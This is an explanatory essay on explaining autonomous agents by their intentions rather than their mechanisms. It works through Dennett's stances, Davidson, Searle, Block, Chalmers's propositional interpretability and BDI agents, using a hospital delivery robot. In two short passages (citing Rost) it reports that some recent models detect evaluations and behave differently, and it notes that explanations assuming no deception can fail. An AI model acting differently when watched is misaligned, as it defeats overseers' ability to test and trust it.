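# Explaining what autonomous agents do by their intentions, including agents that cannot be inspected

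## What is an intention, and when is an agent opaque?

An intention-based explanation accounts for an action by what the agent was trying to bring about. People often explain each other's actions this way, as in "she went to the kitchen to make tea". They now do the same for machines that choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and software assistants. The main alternative is a mechanism-based explanation, which cites the inputs, code or internal steps that produced the action. If the system learned its behaviour from data, the explanation can also cite its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both kinds of explanation belong to explainable AI, the study of how to make AI systems understandable to the people who use, build or regulate them.

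People want such explanations in ordinary situations. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* describes a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a player whose computer-controlled ally blocks the path, and a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal to pursue another. Each wants to know the machine's reasons, which they could not learn by reading its weights.

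### A robot in a hospital corridor

Imagine a robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. One afternoon it leaves the pharmacy, goes past the short corridor to Ward 6, takes a longer one and stops in front of a door. A nurse waiting for the medicine sees it there and wonders why.

The robot is an agent, which means a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Its situation at any moment might include its position, load, battery charge and whatever its sensors detect ahead. Its actions include driving forward, turning, waiting and signalling a door to open. Its policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation. An engineer may have written that rule line by line, or the robot may have learned it in training.

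A policy can also assign probabilities to actions. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability that an agent takes action a in situation s. If the robot waits at a closed door nine times in ten and otherwise turns back, then π(wait | closed door) = 0.9 and π(turn back | closed door) = 0.1. In each situation, the probabilities of all possible actions add to 1. These probabilities describe what the robot does and how often, but not its purpose, so reading them to the nurse would not answer her question.

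A socio-technical system is a set of people, machines and rules that depend on one another, such as road traffic or a hospital ward. The robot is part of one because it depends on porters to keep the corridors clear and on staff to follow the rules for handing over drugs, and the nurses plan their rounds around its arrival.

### Belief, desire and intention

Everyday psychology explains action with three kinds of mental state. Beliefs represent how things are. Desires represent what the agent favours, whether or not it is acting on them. An intention is a goal that the agent has settled on and is now acting to achieve. In the robot, a belief might correspond to a map entry that marks the short corridor as blocked, and desires might correspond to the scores its designers attached to a delivered package and to a full battery. Both scores apply all day, but on this trip the robot is heading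 for Ward 6, not the charging station.

Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, reviewed how ordinary people distinguish intentions from desires and decide whether an act is intentional. A person can desire anything, including what somebody else does, but can intend only their own actions. People reason from desires to intentions ("I intend to A because I want O"), and an intention brings a commitment to act that a desire does not. People call an act intentional only if the agent wanted an outcome, believed that the action would lead to it, intended the action, had the skill to perform it, and was aware of fulfilling the intention while acting. A robot that rolls into Ward 6 because its brakes have failed does not meet these conditions, even if Ward 6 was its destination.

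Philosophers disagree about whether intention is a separate state or only a combination of desire and belief. In 1963 Donald Davidson explained acting with an intention as acting on only a favourable attitude and a suitable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) explains why he later gave this up. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, so the intention can exist before there is any action for the attitude and belief to explain. In another common counterexample, a man wants to answer an insult and, knowing himself, expects that he will, but he is still making up his mind. He has the desire and the belief without the intention.

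The philosopher Michael Bratman built his account of intention on what that case lacks, a decision that settles the question. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls people "planning creatures". They decide in advance, sometimes between equally attractive options, and the decision then guides what they do later in a way that desires and beliefs alone do not. A person can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions, unlike desires, should fit together into a single plan that the agent could carry out if its beliefs are true.

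Bratman also separated intending a result from bringing it about intentionally. He imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, so it is sensible to try for both to raise the chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally. But he did not intend to hit that target in particular, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the other, and he knew he could not hit both. On this view, an observer who sees an agent working towards a result cannot conclude from that alone that the agent intends it.

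Settling a question has a practical use, which Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, applied to the design of machines. Deliberation takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. An agent that weighed every option afresh at every moment would be working from outdated assumptions. A plan reduces the work in two ways:

- It gives the agent a definite problem to solve next. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out how to get it, from the library or from a bookshop.
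- It removes options from consideration. Someone who plans to attend a meeting need not think about anything that would make her miss it.

Once the robot has settled on Ward 6, it only has to choose a route, and it doesn't consider a detour to the charging station unless its battery is running low. A plan that the agent could never reopen would be dangerous, so Bratman and colleagues added an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders. If the override is too sensitive, the agent deliberates constantly and the plan saves no effort, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent carries on through changes that ought to stop it. Their design is an early belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which represents all three fairly directly.

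*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expresses the idea in formal logic. The choice in the title is the goal the agent has picked, and the commitment is defined by the conditions under which the agent may drop it. An agent with an intention keeps pursuing the goal until it has achieved it, knows it to be impossible, or no longer has any use for it. The robot may stop trying to reach Ward 6 when the medicine is there, when a fire has closed the ward, or when a doctor has cancelled the prescription. If it stops when none of these is true, it had at most a goal, not an intention in this sense.

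The logicians defined intention in different ways. Cohen and Levesque built it from goals and commitment, while Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated it as equal in standing to belief and desire and not reducible to them. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, still defends the older philosophical view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. Work on explaining machines has mostly adopted the language of commitment. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), for example, defines an intention as an active and persistent goal that an agent has chosen and committed to, and that therefore guides its actions.

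### Two kinds of opacity

The hospital's technician could easily explain the robot's trip if its program contained the line "current goal: Ward 6", but often no such line is available. An agent is opaque to an observer who cannot read its policy, and *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* distinguishes two ways this happens. The policy may be private, as when a manufacturer keeps a short list of rules secret. Or the observer may have access to the policy but find it too complex to follow, as when a manufacturer hands over a deep neural network with ten million weights learned by trial and error.

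The law can remedy opacity that comes from secrecy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant in a US court will reoffend and whose method is a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It still allowed judges to consult the tool, but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from making its score the deciding factor in a sentence. A disclosure order would largely solve the problem, because any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access.

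The same order would achieve much less with a large neural network. Rost argues that for the most capable AI models even full access to weights and training logs is not enough. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) explains that the weights may not reveal the causal path that led to a particular output. Software tools can estimate which features of the input mattered most, but different tools can give conflicting estimates for the same output. The remaining options are to build a simpler model, accept an approximate explanation, or infer the agent's goals from what it does. Observation can also mislead, because some recent models, as Rost notes, detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently.

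Other authors make much the same distinction under different names. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) calls opacity "accidental" when it comes from secrecy, missing documentation or a badly designed interface, and holds that developers and institutions should reduce it. Opacity "per se" comes from the model's complexity, and people have to manage it because they cannot remove it. The paper's example is a system that helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays, and whose own developers cannot interpret its internal logic. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which concerns power structures, from "standard" opacity, which concerns how the system processes data.

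Opacity also depends on who is looking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), drawing on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, points out that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to a user without the technical skill to question it. A nurse who can't read code will find a robot opaque even if it runs on a few hundred published lines that a technician can follow. She needs training or someone to explain the code, since it has already been disclosed.

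### Reasons, their history and enabling factors

People will try to explain what the robot did whether or not anyone can read its policy, probably in familiar terms. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the field, reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations that use the same concepts as explanations of human behaviour. It therefore helps to know what those concepts are.

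People first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze or a stumble, by plain causes. In one study that Malle reports, people rated how intentional 20 behaviours were, and the ratings almost perfectly predicted whether they would explain each behaviour by a cause or by a reason (a correlation of at least 0.90). He found three types of explanation for intentional acts.

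**Reasons** are the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent formed its intention. They are the default, making up about 80% of explanations. A student explains her choice of psychology by saying she wants to go to graduate school in counselling and thinks psychology is the right preparation. Reasons have to make the act look sensible from the agent's own point of view. "She thought she was late" explains why a woman rushed off even if she had plenty of time. Similarly, "it was taking medicine to Ward 6 and its map showed the short corridor as blocked" explains the robot's detour even if the cleaners had reopened that corridor an hour earlier.

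**The causal history of reasons** covers whatever led the agent to have those reasons, such as upbringing, culture, mood or character. The agent need not have thought about any of it. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, a mother who punishes her son. She may well have reasoned that she should punish him because he broke a window. An observer might correctly add that she is a tyrant, but she did not reason "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son." For the robot, an explanation of this type would be that its manufacturer trained it in buildings where a blocked corridor usually stayed blocked all day.

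**Enabling factors** explain how the agent managed to do what it intended. Malle's example is a basketball player who hit her free throws because she had practised all week. Similarly, the robot reached the door because it had enough charge for the longer route. An explanation of this kind assumes the intention, so it would not help a nurse who wants to know why the robot went that way.

### Four modes of explanation

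Malle's scheme describes how people explain human behavior. Researchers who study explanations of machines often classify explanations by their form instead. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four modes of explanation. The table applies them to the robot stopping before the door, supposing that a patient's bed is coming through.

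| Mode | What it refers to | The robot at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | A purpose, goal, intention or function | The robot stopped in order to let the bed through. |
| Mechanistic | Prior events and stable principles of how things work | The robot stopped because its sensor detected an object within a metre, and its brakes engage at that distance. |
| Counterfactual | How events could have turned out differently | If the doorway had been clear, the robot would have driven on. |
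| Descriptive | The observed event, in other words | The robot stopped because it came to a standstill. |

Other authors call the teleological mode intentional, purposive or functional, and many call the mechanistic mode "causal". Gyevnar and colleagues avoid the word "causal" because in everyday use it covers any reason, including purposes. They concede that description is not strictly explanation, but include it because people often offer it as one. They link the teleological mode to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

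The counterfactual mode can take two forms. The sentence in the table changes the circumstances, which shows what the robot's behaviour depended on but doesn't mention a purpose. A speaker can also change the act, as in "If the robot had not stopped, it would have hit the bed." Gyevnar and colleagues make this point with a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians were not crossing the road, the car would not have stopped" identifies the trigger, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" conveys the reason for stopping.

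## What does it mean to explain a decision by an intention and not a mechanism?

When the nurse says the robot is taking medicine to Ward 6, she is describing the same machine that an engineer would describe in terms of sensors and code. Comparisons of such descriptions usually start with Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. He called them stances and introduced them with the example of a chess-playing computer.

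### Three stances towards the robot

The physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. An observer who knew the charge in the battery, the friction on the wheels and the current in every circuit could in principle calculate where the robot will be in a minute, but in practice there are far too many variables. Dennett (1971) noted in *Intentional Systems* that people use this stance mostly for simple breakdowns, such as a robot that won't move because its battery is flat.

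Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job. A technician who knows that the brakes engage when an object comes within a metre can predict that the robot will stop short of a bed, whatever the sensor is made of. Her prediction holds only while the robot works as designed. Similarly, anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, but if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can predict what it will do only from physics.

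The intentional stance adds the assumption that the system is well designed and will therefore do what is reasonable given its goals and information. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an observer who first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires based on those beliefs.

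Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The robot's camera picked up a cleaning trolley across the short corridor, so the observer credits it with believing that the corridor is blocked. She doesn't credit it with a belief about the trolley's colour, because the colour doesn't affect the delivery. A false belief needs a special explanation. For example, the robot may "think" that the corridor is still blocked because the trolley was there when it last passed.

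The nurse can do all this without knowing whether the robot runs on written rules or a neural network, but her predictions will be less exact. Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering, and someone using the intentional stance often cannot tell which of those a chess computer will play. Similarly, the nurse can predict that the robot will reach Ward 6 but not which side of the corridor it will use. Her predictions are also riskier, since they fail if the robot is broken or badly designed. People use the three stances for different purposes, so the stances do not conflict. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for playing against the computer, the design stance for redesigning it, and the physical stance for repairing it.

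### What stays the same when the route changes

The stances are methods of prediction, but the nurse asked for an explanation. The main argument for answering her with the robot's intention starts from what happens when something gets in the robot's way.

Suppose the technician has a complete record of how the robot reached the ward on one trip, with every motor command and sensor reading. The next day somebody blocks both corridors, and the robot takes the lift and arrives at the same door. The robot's intention to take medicine to Ward 6 explains both trips. The record of the first trip doesn't explain the second and wouldn't have helped anyone predict it, because almost every entry in the new record is different.

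The technician could test this by changing one thing at a time. The table gives invented results for 100 trips under each condition, on the assumption that Ward 9 is further along the same routes.

| What the technician changes | Short corridor | Long corridor | Lift | Trips ending at Ward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 8 | 2 | 99 |
| Blocks the short corridor | 0 | 91 | 9 | 98 |
| Blocks both corridors | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 |
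| Changes the order to Ward 9 | 89 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A robot sent to Ward 6 will usually still get there by another route if a corridor is blocked, but it will go somewhere else if its order changes. If a nurse wants to know why the robot ended up at Ward 6 and not somewhere else, the explanation is its goal rather than its route, and in this sense the goal is the stable cause of its arrival.

Dennett made a similar point with imaginary Martians who can predict human behavior from physics alone. They can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market.

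In a second example, a Martian competes with a human to predict what will follow a telephone call. The human hears Mrs Gardner say that her caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour and should pick up some wine. He predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. The human can ignore the braking because the driver would have dealt with most obstacles and still come home.

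A full account of the robot's program would also cover the blocked corridors. The program presumably contains a route planner that compares the open routes to a stored destination, and a technician who understood the planner could predict the trip by lift. But she would be describing the parts by what they are for, and "stored destination" comes close to naming a goal. The argument for explaining by intention is strongest when the mechanistic explanation is only a record of a single trip, or a list of ten million weights that nobody can interpret.

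In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) grants that an algorithmic explanation may be possible in principle and will often give better predictions. He also wants another kind of explanation, because the algorithmic one may be very hard for people to follow, may predict an action without making clear why the system performed it, and may miss generalisations. He therefore expects one action to have several good explanations.

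### Is a reason a cause?

Anyone who calls the goal a cause takes a side in an old dispute. When Donald Davidson published his essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they held that even someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not giving the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

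They had two main arguments. The first, which Davidson (2001) traced to Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Essays on Actions and Events*, is that causal claims depend on general laws, which people learn by induction from many cases, but people usually know why somebody acted without relying on any such law. The second, the "logical connection" argument, is that a cause has to be distinct from its effect, but nobody can say what an intention to go to Ward 6 is without mentioning going to Ward 6. In *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) lists this argument among the traditional objections to causal theories.

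Davidson accepted that explanations by reasons do not rely on laws, but he denied that this stops them from being causal. He answered the second argument by saying that one event can have several descriptions. "The robot's adoption of the goal of reaching Ward 6" and "the change in memory at 14:02" may describe the same event, though only the first mentions the trip. Whether that event caused the trip cannot depend on how someone describes it.

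Davidson also gave a positive argument that reasons are causes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in *Donald Herbert Davidson*. People often have several reasons for an action but act on only one of them. Suppose that the hospital's charging station is in the long corridor and the robot's battery is half empty. Going that way would make sense both for charging and for reaching Ward 6. The nurse says that the robot went that way because of the delivery, and Davidson held that only a causal connection can make this "because" true. With a robot, the technician can check by cancelling the order. If the robot still goes to the long corridor and plugs itself in, the nurse may have named a reason that it had but was not acting on.

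Elizabeth Anscombe took a different view in her book *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and that the answer places the action in a series of means and ends. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each step explains why he does the one before it, and none of these explanations mentions a mental event that set his arm moving. In a passage that Dennett (1991) quotes in *Real Patterns*, Anscombe says that Aristotle's theory of practical reasoning would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, but she values it for bringing out "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

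Georg Henrik von Wright's related view, in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), treats such explanations as practical inferences. An agent intends to bring something about and believes that this requires a certain act, so the agent sets about doing it. Von Wright argued that observers cannot establish the intention and the belief independently of what the agent sets about doing, whereas they can establish an ordinary cause independently of its effect. On this view, to ascribe an intention to the robot is to understand its turns, waiting and change of route as steps towards Ward 6, not to identify a further event that caused the trip.

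The causal view became dominant, but it has a well-known gap. A reason can cause the action it recommends without being the reason for which the agent acted. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip without meaning to. Similarly, the robot's calculation of a route to Ward 6 might overheat a circuit and release the brakes, so that it rolls down a ramp to the right door. The goal caused the arrival, but the robot did not drive there to deliver anything. A causal theory therefore has to specify which causal paths count as acting for a reason. Davidson eventually concluded that he could not define the power to act freely without using the notion of intention.

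For somebody explaining a machine, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Both could use the test with the cancelled order, one to find the cause and the other to find which goal the trip served. Dennett thinks that a predictive pattern is enough for causation, because if changing one thing reliably changes another, the first has causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a larger crowd in New York, where more people can read it, than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning will also affect the crowd more than changing its colour. He argues that the sign's power is easiest to describe in terms of what people believe.

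### Can the explanation be true of something without a mind?

So far we have treated the robot's goal as real. Many people would say that a robot has no goals of its own and that the nurse's explanation is only a convenient way of talking.

Dennett's position is a form of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable as having them. If the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, then for Dennett that system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". It does not need to be conscious or to have an internal part that corresponds to each belief.

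An obvious worry is that this makes the claim trivial, because if successful prediction is enough, everything has beliefs and desires. Dennett raised this worry himself, using the lectern in the hall where he was speaking as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Using the intentional stance, one would then correctly predict that it will stay put.

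He replies that attributing a "desire" to the lectern doesn't help the observer predict anything new. She already knew that it would stand still and made up a desire to fit. Attributing desires to the robot lets her predict things she didn't know, such as what it will do when somebody blocks a corridor it has never found blocked.

This reply seems to make having a goal depend on how much the observer knows, since the Martians could predict the robot without mentioning goals. Dennett answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. *Real Patterns* makes this more precise by saying that a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found the shorter description.

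His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white dots and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the dots that break it is much shorter. If a random share p of the dots break the rule, the most efficient list takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy from information theory. That is about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 bits when 25% are wrong. When half are wrong, the list takes 900 bits, so the rule no longer shortens the message and there is no pattern left.

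The same test distinguishes the robot from the lectern. "It took medicine to Ward 6 by the quickest open route, except that it waited twice for no clear reason" summarises thousands of motor commands in one sentence, though it leaves out some detail. "The lectern wanted to stay at the centre of the world" is longer than "the lectern didn't move" and adds no information about what the lectern did.

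Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Both may predict well enough to win money by betting. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman named Ella agree on most things but differ on whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones, who predicted she would not, can count it as an exception, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she orders for dinner. If both have equally good records over the long run, Dennett says, there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

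Jerry Fodor required more than a pattern in behaviour. He held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. On his view, the nurse's explanation would be true only if something inside the robot represented Ward 6 as its goal. Paul Churchland instead expected neuroscientists to find a description of people so much better than one based on beliefs that scientists would stop using the idea of belief. Dennett considers both views stronger than the evidence supports.

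### Searle's and Block's objections

John Searle argued that this approach confuses having a mental state with being describable as if one had it. In a 1980 paper, he criticised the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. He also imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rule book. The answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

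He later distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which a thirsty person has, from the "as-if" kind that people ascribe when they say that a dry lawn is thirsty. By this standard, the robot's intention is only the "as-if" kind.

Searle worried that the intentional stance attributes mental states too widely, and Dennett's own examples show why. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path, and Dennett allows that the intentional stance works a little even for lightning. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, likewise argues that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states.

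Searle can accept the results of the blocked-corridor test, which would be the same if nobody were watching. But he denies that passing such a test gives the robot a goal of its own. The disagreement is therefore about what the word "intention" requires. It matters when people infer more from the word, such as that the robot understands what medicine is or deserves blame for a late delivery.

Ned Block objected in 1981 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a computer. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. For an hour it talks as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

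A robot could work in the same way, with a table that lists an action for every possible history of sensor readings. The table would be too large to build. If the sensors gave one of just ten readings each second, covering all the histories of 80 seconds would take 10⁸⁰ entries, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, and such a robot would pass the blocked-corridor test because its table has an entry for that case too. Yet no goal inside the robot guides one choice after another. The entries are independent, and they fit together because of the purpose of whoever wrote them. If an intention is a commitment that guides what an agent does, as Bratman and others define it, Block's case shows that behaviour cannot strictly prove that an agent has one.

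Dennett thinks that, for systems that could actually exist, rich enough behaviour severely limits what can be inside. He starts with a thermostat so simple that it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well. Nothing about it makes its states concern heat in particular. He then imagines adding an eye that can see people shivering, an ear, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition requires more internal organisation and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. In the end, its states have practically only one sensible interpretation. The delivery robot falls somewhere in between. Its map and door signals would be useless for controlling a boiler, but its parts could probably deliver parcels in an office just as well as medicine in a hospital.

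### Goals without mental states

Chalmers proposes a way to use this kind of explanation without settling whether machines have minds. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. For example, a person can believe that it is hot outside or want it to be. People usually think of these attitudes as mental states, so saying that a robot has them invites Searle's objection. Chalmers suggests using generalised propositional attitudes instead, which he defines as not requiring a mind. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

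Chalmers acknowledges that the change is partly one of vocabulary. He thinks there are several notions close to "belief" and that disputes over which of them is real belief are at least partly verbal. The generalised attitudes can still explain what a system does, because they keep the principle that links attitudes to action. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

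He uses these attitudes to define a research programme, propositional interpretability, whose aim is to work out a system's attitudes from its internal workings and surroundings. Knowing which concepts are active inside a system is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters as well as the content, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

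The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For the robot, part of such a log might look like this:

- Judgement (probability 0.9): the short corridor is blocked.
- Goal: the medicine is at Ward 6.
- Goal: I take the long corridor.
- Action: I turn left.

An engineer with such a log would not have to guess the robot's goal from its route. Existing methods are much better at finding something like beliefs than goals. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play Othello, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from its internal activity. The probes could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers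 notes that the method does not obviously extend to goals, because researchers must independently know the correct answers to train a probe. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Such a vocabulary would help with a tension in some work on explaining machines. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* says that AI systems do not possess beliefs, desires or intentions, because they have no consciousness or subjective experience. It then proposes to infer the intentions of opaque agents by watching them, and to base explanations on those intentions. If the agents have no intentions, there are none to infer, and the explanations are at best useful fictions.

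The paper defines an intention as a goal to which the agent has committed itself, and this definition doesn't mention consciousness. This suggests that the proposal is consistent if "intention" is read in Chalmers's generalised sense. An explanation can then be right or wrong about which goal is guiding the agent. However, an intention of this kind cannot support every conclusion that people draw from human intentions. For example, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those kinds.

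### When is an intention enough to judge a decision?

Even if explanations by intention can be true, they may leave out too much to be useful when a machine's decision harms somebody. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that they are often good enough for assessing whether an automated decision was justified. He discusses systems that learn from labelled examples, such as those that advise on parole, loans or medical diagnoses.

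Zerilli begins with how people explain each other's decisions. When a judge gives a lenient sentence, the explanation on the public record is that she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to help him reform. Nobody asks for a scan of her brain, though its workings are too complex to follow step by step. If a similarly opaque machine takes over her job, Zerilli sees no reason, other things being equal, to demand a deeper explanation from it.

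He then argues that an explanation needs two properties, whoever or whatever made the decision. It has to be short enough to understand, and it has to track the system's behaviour closely enough that someone who knows the explanation can predict further decisions much better than by chance. Prediction tests whether the stated reasons led to the decision. If they did, they should lead to the same decision when the situation recurs. Prediction alone is not enough, since someone could run a copy of the system and forecast every output without understanding any of them.

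Zerilli applies this to a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to classify the risk of reoffending. Those facts, and the generalisations the network learned in training, play the role of its beliefs. One simplified generalisation might be that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. Others might take earlier offences and good behaviour into account. Anyone who knew these rules could predict that the network would class a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low-risk.

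Real systems can be nearly as easy to predict. Zerilli cites a study of a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables. The researchers could predict its results from little more than age and number of previous convictions.

The best example in Zerilli's paper is a network trained to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. Zerilli restates this as a belief that snow in a picture indicates a wolf. This explanation is short, and a reviewer can use it to predict the network's mistakes. It also gives her a reason to reject the decision, since snow is not a property of wolves. An explanation can therefore be enough to judge a decision even when the decision is bad.

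Zerilli admits that the goals of these systems add little to an explanation. The parole network's only goal is to assign a risk score, so almost all of the explanation comes from its beliefs. The delivery robot can pursue different goals on different trips, so the nurse learns much more from knowing its goal.

Zerilli also names cases in which his standard is not met or not enough:

- Sometimes a large number of features contribute about equally to a decision. A short list of them will not predict well, and a complete list will be too long to understand.
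- Sometimes the reason is clear but nobody knows what to make of it. One system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely explanation was that hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively, but not every strange correlation has an explanation that people can find.
- Simple systems may call for a fuller account of how they work, and they can usually provide one.

His argument also assumes that the systems cannot deceive anyone. He says they are too simple to have ulterior motives, so observers can take their reasons at face value. This is reasonable for a network that sorts pictures of dogs, but not for every agent. As Rost pointed out, some recent models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so an explanation that predicted their behaviour during testing might fail afterwards.

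### Questions that need a mechanism

Faults are the clearest case where an intention is not enough. The intentional stance assumes that the system is well designed and working properly, so it cannot predict when or how the system will fail. Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. If the robot stops in an empty corridor, the nurse can invent a goal that would make stopping sensible, but the technician may find a loose cable. Zerilli agrees that repairing or improving a system can require detailed knowledge of how it works.

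An explanation that cites only a goal can also hide a bias. Suppose the robot always reaches Ward 6 later than the other wards because in training it learned to avoid corridors full of visitors. "It was delivering medicine" is true of every trip but doesn't explain the delay. An explanation that does mention a bias may name the wrong source. In one of Zerilli's examples, a model that predicts reoffending receives a prisoner's age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well and alert a reviewer to the problem, but an engineer who took it literally would look for an input that isn't there. She needs to know how the model uses age and criminal history.

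Finally, an intention inferred from the robot's past trips predicts what it will do in situations unlike those people have observed only if it keeps behaving as though it had that goal. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that a model of an agent's goals will carry over to new conditions only if it reflects the causes that produce the behaviour, and building such a model requires further assumptions about how the agent works. The robot may have found Ward 6 on every trip so far by the blue sign beside its door. If the hospital moves the sign to a storeroom, the nurse will still expect her medicine at the ward, and only someone who knows how the robot recognises the door can tell her to look in the storeroom.

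## How do agents built from goals and plans explain themselves?

Some machines contain a line like "current goal: Ward 6" because programmers built them out of beliefs, goals and plans. These machines are called BDI agents, and they are based on the design by Bratman and colleagues. If the robot is a BDI agent, its data already contains the answer to the nurse's question, but a program still has to find the right entries and turn them into a sentence she can use.

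### The cycle of a BDI agent

A BDI agent repeats the same few steps for as long as it runs. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the standard version. For the robot, one round might go like this:

1. It updates its beliefs. The camera detects a trolley, and the program changes the map entry for the short corridor to "blocked", removing anything that contradicts the new entry.
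2. It selects a goal. The program lists what the robot could pursue, such as a delivery or a recharge, and filters out whatever is unachievable or conflicts with its other intentions. A goal that passes the filter becomes an intention.
3. It adopts a plan. Most BDI programs choose from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger (a new goal of reaching Ward 6), a condition (the long corridor is clear) and a body, which lists the steps.
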